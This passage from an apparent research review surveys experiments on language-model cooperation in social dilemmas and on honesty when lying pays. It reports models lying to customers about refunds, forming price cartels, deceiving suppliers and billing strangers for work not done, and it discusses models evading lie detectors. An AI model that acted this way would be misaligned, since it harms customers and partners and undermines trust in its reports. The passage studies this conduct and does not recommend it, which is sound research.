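| GPT-4o | 20% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 8% |

Exploitation is not the only cause of low scores. A model playing tit-for-tat would score only a little over 50%, because it would stop cooperating with the partner that always defects. But even Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 34% in the neutral version is too low to be explained by tit-for-tat, because the model must have withheld cooperation from the partner that always cooperates at least 32% of the time.

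The moral stories raised cooperation in all nine models. For most models, the contract story had the largest effect and the privacy story the smallest, even though violating privacy harms outsiders and breaking the contract harms only the partner. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models treated a business partner better than a competitor.

The survival threat lowered cooperation in every model, but some still took large risks. In rounds where a wrong choice could end the simulation, GPT-4o always stayed above the threshold in the neutral version, but only 54% of the time in the moral stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded most to its partner's behavior, matching the partner's previous move about 76% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 consistently defected in the prisoner's dilemma version of the cleaner story, whatever its partner did.

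### Reasoning before choosing

Three of the nine models in MoralSim cooperated less than a quarter of the time even in the moral stories. Two of those three, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025) tested the effect of reasoning more directly in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. They had GPT-4o play one round of a four-player public goods game. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a project that doubles the points and divides them equally among the four players. A player who contributes gets back 50 of their own 100 points, whatever the others do.

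GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once, but in 33 when told to reason in 15 steps first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again cut cooperation by about 58%. Studies of people have also found that deliberation reduces cooperation, although that interpretation is disputed.

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, running each model 100 times on each game. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to a partner, who receives double.

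| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The two largest drops in cooperation are between separately released models, which may differ in more than reasoning. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because the researchers only switched on the model's thinking mode. Its cooperation barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 defected even without a reasoning mode. The experiments with GPT-4o are therefore better evidence that reasoning itself can reduce cooperation, at least in that model.

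Over repeated rounds, the defectors did well against cooperators but badly among themselves. Li and Shirado had groups of four agents play ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points, and groups of only o1 averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

A likely reason for the drop is that models analyze a repeated game as if it had one round. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found this in the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, it let p be the probability that its partner cooperates and compared

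cooperating: 3p

defecting: 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 4p + 1.

Since 4p + 1 is always larger, it chose to defect. The arithmetic is correct but assumes p is fixed, although defecting now may make the partner less likely to cooperate later.

The researchers had models play 30 rounds against "generous" programs, which support mutual cooperation, and "extortionate" ones, whose responses give them the larger share. Qwen3-8B's cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher with the generous programs than with the extortionate ones. When the researchers added a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, the gap grew to 80 points. Cooperation with the generous programs stayed high, while cooperation with the extortionate ones still collapsed.

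The reminder restored reciprocity in Qwen3-8B, but it did not simply make the model better at earning points. Against a standard extortionate strategy, a player scores highest by continuing to cooperate, because the two players' payoffs rise together. By retaliating, Qwen3-8B gave up points but avoided being exploited, much as people do.

An instruction-tuned model, which answers without extended reasoning, did not improve with the same reminder. Llama 3.1 8B had the opposite weakness, tending to cooperate more with extortionate programs than with generous ones, and more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. In single-round games with no information about the partner's reputation, the three reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think) cooperated 60% of the time, and the two instruction-tuned ones (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B) 20%. Li and Shirado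 found the reverse, so reasoning does not reduce cooperation in every model and with every prompt.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

If capable models defect because it pays, they should cooperate again when the rules are changed so that cooperation pays. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such changes in a prisoner's dilemma (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1, S = 0), a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma. Six models played in every combination, each instructed to maximize its own total points.

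Without any added mechanism, five of the six models defected almost every time: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20% of the time.

**Repetition** lets the same players meet again. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and players saw the last three rounds. That chance is above the minimum for cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma, which is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 50% by the grim trigger formula.

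Under **reputation**, players get a new partner every round and see a record of that partner's recent actions. In a fuller version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners behaved, which helps them tell a free rider from someone who was punishing one.

**Mediation** lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Two players who delegate get 2 each. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on that player's behalf, so the other player gets at most 1 and can't exploit the one who delegated.

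**Contracts** let players agree on binding payments that depend on their moves. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 1.5, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 for mutual cooperation. Cooperating against a defector earns 1.5, more than the 1 for mutual defection. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does.

The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all of them voted, and they then played under the winning proposal. The following table shows payoffs averaged over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The scores measure earnings rather than cooperation rates, so a model can score above 1 at another's expense.

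| Mechanism | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.13 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, basic | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
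| Mediation | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Contracts and mediation worked best. One good proposal was usually enough, because the other models recognized it and voted for it. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned less under contracts because it was sometimes too generous to models that defected.

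Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever models earned more. The six models started with equal shares of the population, and the better earners' shares grew over 1,000 steps. Average earnings rose to 0.99 under repetition and to about 1 under mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. The models learned nothing during the simulation, but those that did badly at profitable cooperation became rarer.

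Cooperation was much weaker when partners changed. Average earnings were 0.59 under repetition but only 0.32 and 0.23 under the two forms of reputation, even though the researchers proved that cooperation can be stable under both. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Cooperation also fell when the models had more information and when further rounds were more likely, although the latter should have encouraged it. The models apparently did not treat a good record as a reason to cooperate, so making cooperation profitable is not enough if a model does not recognize why it is profitable.

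In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, varying the chance of another round between 70% and 90% made little difference. All of these values are above 50%, the threshold below which future rounds are too unlikely to justify cooperating, so the result does not show whether the models would cooperate less below it.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, repeated the single-round prisoner's dilemma with newer models, sampling each decision ten times. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemini 3 Flash all defected essentially every time. The researchers then told the models how similar they were to their partner, from 0% to 100%. Six of the eight always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity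 level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%.

Some of the models treated the score as the probability b that the partner would make the same choice. With the CoopEval payoffs, if a partner that does not match always defects, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2b and defecting has a payoff of 1, so cooperating is better when b exceeds 50%. If a partner that does not match does the opposite, the expected payoff of defecting is b + 3(1 − b), and the threshold rises to 75%. Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound, since a player's choice does not cause its partner's. The models' explanations mostly cited their own payoff and rarely the welfare of both players, so even this cooperation seems to have come from an estimate that it would bring them a higher payoff.

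### Self-interest or an instruction to score points

When a model is told to maximize its own points in a prisoner's dilemma played once, defecting is the only correct answer. Its defection shows that it followed the instruction, but is little evidence of what it would do for a user who cared about fairness. This objection applies to the baseline in CoopEval, where Tewolde and colleagues gave the instruction deliberately because game theory assumes that the payoffs include everything a player cares about.

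The goal stated in the prompt does not explain all the defection, however. The prompts in MoralSim and in the experiments by Li and Shirado named no goal, yet o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B still mostly defected. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.3 70B was told to maximize its long-run payoff, written reasoning lowered its cooperation in a trust game by 93 percentage points. The instruction was the same with and without reasoning, so it cannot alone account for the drop. In simpler games, the same model often cooperated fully with or without reasoning.

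*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied a task in which agents lost nothing by helping and did best by sharing information freely. Even so, 39.3% of OpenAI o3's private thoughts contained explicit reasoning in favor of defection, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Withholding help earned o3 nothing, so neither an order to score points nor rational self-interest explains this reasoning well. The model seems to have treated the shared task as a negotiation.

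How often a model cooperates depends heavily on the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of trials in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, where the cooperative option was to "give" points to a partner. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), the same model cooperated only 8.3% of the time in repeated games whose options were labeled with arbitrary letters. Its partners' behavior can't be the main reason for the low rate, because the rate never exceeded 18.5%, even in the first round, before the model had seen any partner's move. The studies differed in wording, payoffs and game length, so it isn't clear which of these mattered most.

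Training matters too, because models given the same prompts behave very differently. Among the 25 models Affonso tested, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models did not consistently cooperate less. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 mini, but Gemini 3 Flash reached 56.8%, far above Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Neither interpretation fits all of these results. More plausibly, a model given points but no stated goal has to infer one, and both its training and the wording of the prompt affect which goal it infers. Reasoning may then make it act more consistently on that goal. In one of Li and Shirado's trials, the steps that GPT-4o wrote for itself ended with ensuring its self-interest, which nobody had asked it to do. That could reflect a motive of its own or a pattern learned from game theory textbooks, which assume that players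 are selfish. A cleaner test would give the same model the same game with and without the instruction to maximize points. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but did not do so at scale.

### The last round and the newest models

Cooperation in a repeated game may be profitable, so the final round is a better test of whether a model cooperates when defection pays more. Affonso told the models that they would play ten rounds, so no player could punish a defection in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth round, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 58.9% of the time.

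Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not have applied the logic of the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. If about six in ten partners had cooperated in the ninth round, those rates would lead it to cooperate in about 57% of final rounds. Its final-round behavior therefore looks like ordinary reciprocity that continued after it stopped being useful. The evidence is also limited because these models played only one trial of each combination of game and opponent.

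Experiments from late 2026 focus more on whether models help each other than on standard social dilemmas. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8 with four models from other companies (GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 generally showed the most apparent concern for other models, but it showed more when helping meant giving up less.

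In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was willing in some settings to give up resources for another agent, but became much less willing when the prompt described repeated evaluations. Repetition should make cooperation more useful to a strategic player, so a calculation of future benefits does not easily explain why the model cooperated when the prompt did not describe repeated evaluations.

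## Honesty in language model agents when lying is profitable

Lying for profit is a form of defection, but it is harder to measure than a move in a prisoner's dilemma, because a false statement can also be a mistake. A customer service agent that wrongly refuses a refund may be protecting the company's money, or it may have misread the refund policy.

### Lies and errors

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) separates lies from errors by comparing a model's answers with and without a reason to deceive. False answers to plain questions are errors, usually called hallucinations. A model lies when it can answer a question correctly but gives a false answer once the prompt asks it to deceive or makes deception useful. If a model names the wrong capital of Australia in 2 of 100 neutral conversations, but in 60 of 100 when it is selling flights to Sydney, ignorance explains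 very few of the 60 wrong answers.

Lying and ordinary error seem to work differently inside a model. Huan and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to lie, then switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The model's rate of false answers fell to about its ordinary error rate.

### When honesty pays

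An agent may tell the truth because training has made it honest, or only because lying doesn't pay at the moment. Suppose a lie gains the agent g, and someone catches it with probability q, which costs the agent L. Compared with telling the truth, lying is worth g − qL on average, so honesty pays when

qL > g.

The table uses a lie that gains $20 and costs $100 if someone catches it.

| Chance of catching the lie | Average value of lying | Cost L above which honesty pays |
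|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 − 30 = −$10 | $67 |
| 20% | 20 − 20 = $0 | $100 |
| 10% | 20 − 10 = $10 | $200 |
| 1% | 20 − 1 = $19 | $2,000 |

An agent that only maximizes its reward is honest at 30% and lies at 10%, while an agent with a lasting disposition to be honest tells the truth at both. As with cooperation, only a test in which lying earns more reward than honesty can distinguish them.

Raising the penalty L can make up for a lower chance q of catching a lie, but only if honest agents face the penalty less often than dishonest ones. If an honest agent is falsely accused with probability f, honesty is more profitable when (q − f)L > g, where g is the gain from lying. With g at $20, f at 5% and q at 10%, L has to exceed $400. If q falls to 5%, honest and dishonest agents face the penalty equally often, and no value of L is large enough.

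### Agents that know what the company owes

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, in which a model handles customers for a company that would profit from denying valid claims. Its 112 cases cover retail refunds, airline refunds, security deposits, subscription cancellations, billing disputes, health insurance claims, vehicle recalls and debt collection. Each case is based on a real law or a retailer's published policy. The customer is right in 64 cases, and the other 48, where denial is correct, test whether the model and the grader recognize a justified refusal.

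Before each conversation, the model reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to. The prompt states that no customer is present and nothing is at stake. The researchers score the conversation for lying only if the model answers correctly.

The same model then talks to a simulated customer for up to ten turns and takes a final action, such as issuing a refund or store credit. A private note sets the incentive. One version tells the model to resolve the request accurately. Another gives it a business reason to deny the claim, such as a mark against its record for every cash refund, without mentioning lying. A third orders it to lie. Another model, GPT-5.1, identifies false claims and has to support each with a matching quotation from the agent.

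The researchers tested eighteen models. The table shows how often ten of them lied, averaged over customers who started with low, medium or high trust in the agent.

| Model | With a business incentive | When ordered to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 87% |
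| Grok 4.3 | 24% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 86% |

With the neutral note, none of the sixteen models with reported figures lied more than 2.1% of the time, so the incentive accounts for nearly all the lying in the middle column. Some of the counted lies were invented fees or deadlines, which the knowledge check did not cover, rather than denials of the customer's entitlement. Among fifteen models, the average lying rate under the incentive was 21.9%, or 14.7% when counting only conversations in which the agent never disclosed the correct remedy.

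The eleven models that lied most lied equally often to customers with low and high initial trust, even though low-trust customers caught about 72% of lies and high-trust customers about 32%. The note in the refund cases set no penalty for getting caught, so L was zero and lying was profitable however often customers noticed. The result is therefore not evidence against the qL > g condition.

That also makes the low rates more impressive. Nothing in the refund note made honesty profitable, yet GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied under the incentive and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. This is good evidence that their honesty does not depend entirely on immediate rewards, at least in short customer service conversations. It does not show which part of their training made them honest, or whether they were ever rewarded for it.

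### Agents that run businesses

An agent running a business has many more chances to profit from dishonesty. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model runs a simulated vending machine. It emails suppliers, researches products and directs a second agent that stocks the machine and sets prices. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the business runs for a simulated year and the score is the final bank balance. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark lists adversarial suppliers, who are not always honest, among the additions to this version. In a variant called the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

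The behavior of Claude models in these simulations has changed back and forth between versions. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, but it did not lie about refunds, which fits its near-zero lying rate in KnownLieBench.

Opus 4.8 also earned less than Opus 4.7, but honesty may not be the main reason. It did better at a lower reasoning setting, and Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled its working memory and forced it to condense its records more often. Even at the lower setting it earned less than Opus 4.7, so honesty may still have reduced its earnings.

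Later models did not show the same restraint. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing could be illegal but later moved toward it. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

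In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported that none of the three models colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. Starting from $500, they ended with averages of $9,235, $14,428 and $10,537 respectively. Opus 5.5 earned less than the other two and less than Opus 5, so deceiving suppliers did not guarantee a high profit. Because the results compare different models, they show that honesty varies between releases but not that further learning made any one model less honest.

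Agents can also cheat when it earns nothing. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. The company voided the invoices, and none of the seven agents earned any revenue. Qwen 3.8 may have predicted that the recipients would pay, but it may also have pursued its goal without considering whether the invoices would work or what would happen if it were caught.

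### A penalty based on complaints

A marketplace can try to make lying unprofitable even if it can't check every claim. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace where language models write product listings. Each merchant sees some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings, and can invent further features to attract buyers. Instructing the models to list only genuine features did little, and the fabrication rate under competitive pressure stayed between 63% and 80%.

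The platform observes only complaints. Some misled buyers complain, and so do some satisfied buyers by mistake. Yang and colleagues also assumed that buyers trust highly rated sellers more and are less likely to notice when those sellers mislead them. After each round, the platform lowers the merchant's rating by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here r is the current rating on a scale from 0 to 1, D is the complaint rate, and c sets the overall severity. The tolerance τ (about 0.075) excludes from the penalty the complaints that an honest seller would normally receive. The factor with λ (about 3.6) makes the penalty larger for highly rated sellers. Ratings recover gradually, and a lower rating means fewer sales.

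With c = 1 and a complaint rate of 10%, a seller with a perfect rating loses 4.6 × 0.025 = 0.115, or more than half a star on a five-star scale, and a seller with a rating of 0.5 loses 2.8 × 0.025 = 0.07. An honest seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing.

In terms of the earlier condition, g is the extra sales that a false claim brings now, and qL is the expected loss of later sales. The λ factor raises L for trusted sellers to offset their lower chance of detection, q. The right λ depends on how quickly detection falls as ratings rise, a rate the researchers assumed rather than measured.

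This rule did better with all four models than six alternatives, including no penalty, on a combined measure of harm to buyers and honest sellers. Under it, honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty with no tolerance.

The penalty alone hardly reduced fabrication. Merchants became much more honest only when the researchers also sent them a note after their rating fell, telling them that a change they had made was hurting them and they should reverse it. Keeping the note in place lowered the fabrication rate by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. If the note appeared only in the round after a fall, merchants resumed fabricating once their ratings recovered.

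Yang and colleagues interpret this as honesty out of self-interest, because the notes never mentioned honesty and merchants whose ratings did not depend on complaints kept fabricating. But no group received the note without the penalty, and the lasting version told merchants not to repeat the change, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lost sales from that of the instruction. It suggests that making qL larger than g is not enough to produce honesty if the agent fails to connect the loss with the lie.

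The tolerance also gives a careful liar some room. Suppose misled buyers complain with probability q, satisfied buyers with probability f, and a merchant's false claims mislead a share x of its buyers. The complaint rate is then qx + f(1 − x). If the tolerance is 1.5f, the merchant avoids any penalty as long as

x ≤ 0.5f / (q − f).

When f is 5%, the merchant can mislead about 3% of buyers if q is 80%, 10% if q is 30%, half if q is 10%, and all of them if q is 7.5%. Raising c doesn't help, because the penalty never begins.

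When the researchers told models to exploit the tolerance in this way, the models fabricated too much, at rates of 47% to 77%, and their ratings collapsed. All four models are well behind the current frontier, so newer ones might better judge how much they can fabricate before their ratings fall.

### Rewarding admissions

Developers can also reward a model for admitting misconduct, which would reveal lies that checks miss. Suppose an agent that admits a lie pays L for certain but receives a bonus A. Admitting it is better than hiding it if A − L > −qL, or

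A > (1 − q)L.

The bonus must also be small enough that lying and then admitting it is worse than telling the truth, so g + A − L < 0, or

A < L − g.

A bonus can get the agent to admit a lie without making it profitable to lie and confess only if qL > g, the same condition as before. With g = $20, L = $100 and q = 30%, any bonus between $70 and $80 works. If q falls to 10%, the agent needs a bonus of more than $90 to admit a lie, but any bonus above $80 makes it profitable to lie and confess. In this simple model, rewarding admissions can't restore deterrence when checks are too rare.

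The developer could instead drop the penalty for misconduct that the model admits. The model could then avoid the penalty by confessing but would keep what it gained, so its admissions would provide information without discouraging the misconduct. A bonus for every admission would also reward false confessions, so the developer would still need a way to check each admission. No independent published study appears to test whether models trained this way keep admitting misconduct once doing so lowers their reward.

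Rewarding a model for statements that a lie detector accepts has a similar weakness, because the model can earn the reward by learning to evade the detector instead of being honest.

### Training for and against honesty

KnownLieBench also reports an attempt to change how often a model lies. Llama 3.1 8B handled cases and was then trained to imitate its highest-scoring conversations. One method scored conversations by the final action, favoring either the company or the customer. Another scored them by whether GPT-5.1 had marked a lie, favoring either deception or honesty. The table shows how often the model then lied in new cases with a business incentive.

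| What the reward depended on | Before training | Trained toward the company or deception | Trained toward the customer or honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final action | 51% | 52% | 40% |
| Presence of a lie | 47% | 52% | 45% |

Only the fall in the lying rate from 51% to 40% was statistically clear, and it came from rewarding the correct outcome rather than truthful statements. An agent that intends to grant a refund has little reason to lie about it, so the training may have changed the model's goal more than its willingness to lie.

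Deception training did not increase lying, but this is weak evidence that honesty is hard to remove. The model was already lying about half the time. It had also reached the company's preferred outcome in only 10% of the practice conversations, compared with 49% for the customer's, so it had fewer successful examples to learn from. Reinforcement learning during live conversations made no clear difference in either direction, but that training lasted only 50 steps.

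With the neutral note, training on conversations that GPT-5.1 had graded for lying also made the model's lies succeed more often. The share that succeeded rose from 41% to 77% after deception training and to 76% after honesty training, so the direction of the reward can't explain the increase. The researchers measured this when lying brought no benefit, so it does not show that lies became more effective when lying was beneficial.

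### Training for sales, votes and attention

Dishonesty can also grow when nobody rewards it directly. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and prompted them to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote competing messages, and GPT-4o mini played twenty people who chose the one they preferred. The model then learned to imitate the winning messages. In a second version, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

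The table gives results for the second version on products, candidates and stories outside the training set. The last column shows how often the trained model beat its original version.

| Task and model | False or misleading messages before | After | Contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.3% | 50.5% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 2.6% | 55.9% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.2% | 53.0% |
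| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 54.9% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.8% | 57.5% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 5.5% | 52.4% |

El and Zou emphasize the relative changes, including a 189% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task, but harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons across both training methods and every type of harm measured.

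These messages may not have been lies in the strict sense. In one post, the trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the source article said at least 78. The model had the correct figure, but the grader checked only whether the text was accurate, which does not rule out carelessness. A sales pitch that described a watch case as silicone, when the product description named no material, is similarly hard to classify.

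The audience saw only the messages, not the facts behind them, so it had little chance of catching a false claim. With q this close to zero, training favors an invented detail even if it gives only a small advantage. The same thing happened in Trust-and-Split, where a model learned from the game's rewards alone to misstate the rules to a partner that believed it.

### How unrelated training can affect honesty

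Training can affect honesty even when it involves no audience and no sales. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small open models on insecure code, wrong math solutions or bad medical advice. They then tested the models on two benchmarks. MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. DeceptionBench also checks for conflicts between a model's reasoning and its answer.

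Llama 3.1 8B initially behaved deceptively in 26.9% of cases on DeceptionBench. The rate rose to 34.5% after training on severely wrong medical advice and fell to 22.2% after training on correct advice. Training on wrong math lowered its honesty score from 56.9 to 34.3 on one part of MASK but raised it on another. These models had not been trained to lie for gain, but they became less honest when the test gave them a reason to lie.

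Hu and colleagues also mixed bad medical advice into ordinary training data. When the bad advice made up 1% of the mixture, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score on part of MASK fell by 25% relative to the original model, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell by only 8%. Llama did not consistently become more deceptive as the share of bad data grew. Its deception rate on DeceptionBench was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. So 1% can be enough to damage one model's honesty, but that threshold doesn't apply to models in general.

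A further experiment used approval as the training signal. Llama 3.1 8B acted as a therapist for simulated users, who rated its replies, and then learned from the conversations the users liked best. Some users were "biased", meaning they brought harmful attitudes to the conversation. After training, the model's deception rate on DeceptionBench was 27.9% with no biased users, 30.5% when 10% of users were biased, 28.8% at 20% and 36.5% when all were. The increase at 10% is too small to mean much, especially since the rate fell at 20%, but the increase when all users were biased is harder to dismiss.

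The reason given for the reward during training may also affect how far such effects spread. But a developer who rewards honesty and later trains the same model to please its users could plausibly weaken that honesty without rewarding a lie.

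## People who learned to cooperate under incentives, tested afterwards

Experimenters have tested much of this question on people, but nobody seems to have done the same with a language model. They randomly assign volunteers to games in which cooperation does or doesn't pay, then give everyone a decision in which generosity only costs money. Unlike a newly initialized learner, these volunteers arrive with years of experience in which cooperation was usually rewarded. A few minutes of a laboratory game can strengthen or weaken their habit of cooperating, and it is often hard to tell which has happened.

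### Twenty minutes of cooperation or defection

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had 96 people play about 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a series of partners. Some played cooperative games, with T = 5 and a 7/8 chance that each round would be followed by another with the same partner. The others played uncooperative games, with T = 6 and a 1/8 chance of another round. In both, R was 4, P was 1 and S was 0. By the grim trigger formula, only the cooperative games gave a self-interested player a reason to cooperate. People cooperated in about 71% of their decisions in the cooperative games and 15% in the uncooperative ones.

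Everyone then played four games once each, anonymously. In the dictator game, a player divides 100 units with someone who has no say. In this version of the trust game, the first player could send 50 units, which tripled before the second player received them. The table shows what people did.

| Decision | After cooperative games | After uncooperative games |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game: share given away | 22.7% | 9.5% |
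| Public goods game: share contributed | 39.5% | 26.2% |
| Trust game: people who sent their money | 54.6% | 46.2% |
| Trust game: share returned | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Ultimatum game: share offered | 38.3% | 35.0% |

The difference in sending money was too uncertain to count as an effect. The difference in ultimatum offers was small, perhaps because even a selfish player has a reason to offer enough that the other player won't reject it. Lower income can't explain why players gave less after uncooperative games, because those players started with a larger sum and finished the first stage slightly richer than the others.

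Players weren't told the results between these decisions, so they could read the new rules but, as in a frozen test, could not learn from the new payoffs.

The experiment had no baseline group that went straight to the dictator game, so the gap of 13 percentage points could mean that the cooperative games raised giving, that the uncooperative games lowered it, or both. Peysakhovich and Rand acknowledge this, and predict that people in countries with strong institutions, such as the United States, would give about as much without playing the earlier games as the cooperative group did after playing them. If they are right, the experiment mainly shows that people can quickly learn to be less generous.

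A 2018 experiment gives some support to that reading. In it, 168 people played the dictator game before and after playing long and short repeated games like these. Their giving fell from about 25% to 19%, whether the long or the short games came last. But cooperation in the long games was only about 55%, which may have been too low to form a habit. Some of the fall may also have come from playing the dictator game twice.

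### Habits and expectations

Peysakhovich and Rand explain their results with the social heuristics hypothesis. In daily life, helping others usually benefits the helper, because those helped may return the favor or tell others about it. People therefore develop a rule of thumb to cooperate and apply it automatically, even in an unusual situation where nobody will know what they did. If they stop to think, they may notice that the situation is unusual and override the rule. The hypothesis predicts that the effects of earlier incentives will carry over, but less in people who deliberate.

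To test this, the researchers gave everyone three short problems with tempting wrong answers. One asked when a patch of mold that doubles in size every day, and covers a loaf in 12 days, had covered half the loaf. The tempting answer is 6 days, but the correct answer is 11. Among the 65 people who got at least one problem wrong, the average share passed on across the five decisions was 41% after cooperative games and 25% after uncooperative ones. Among the 31 who got everything right, the figures were 33% and 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

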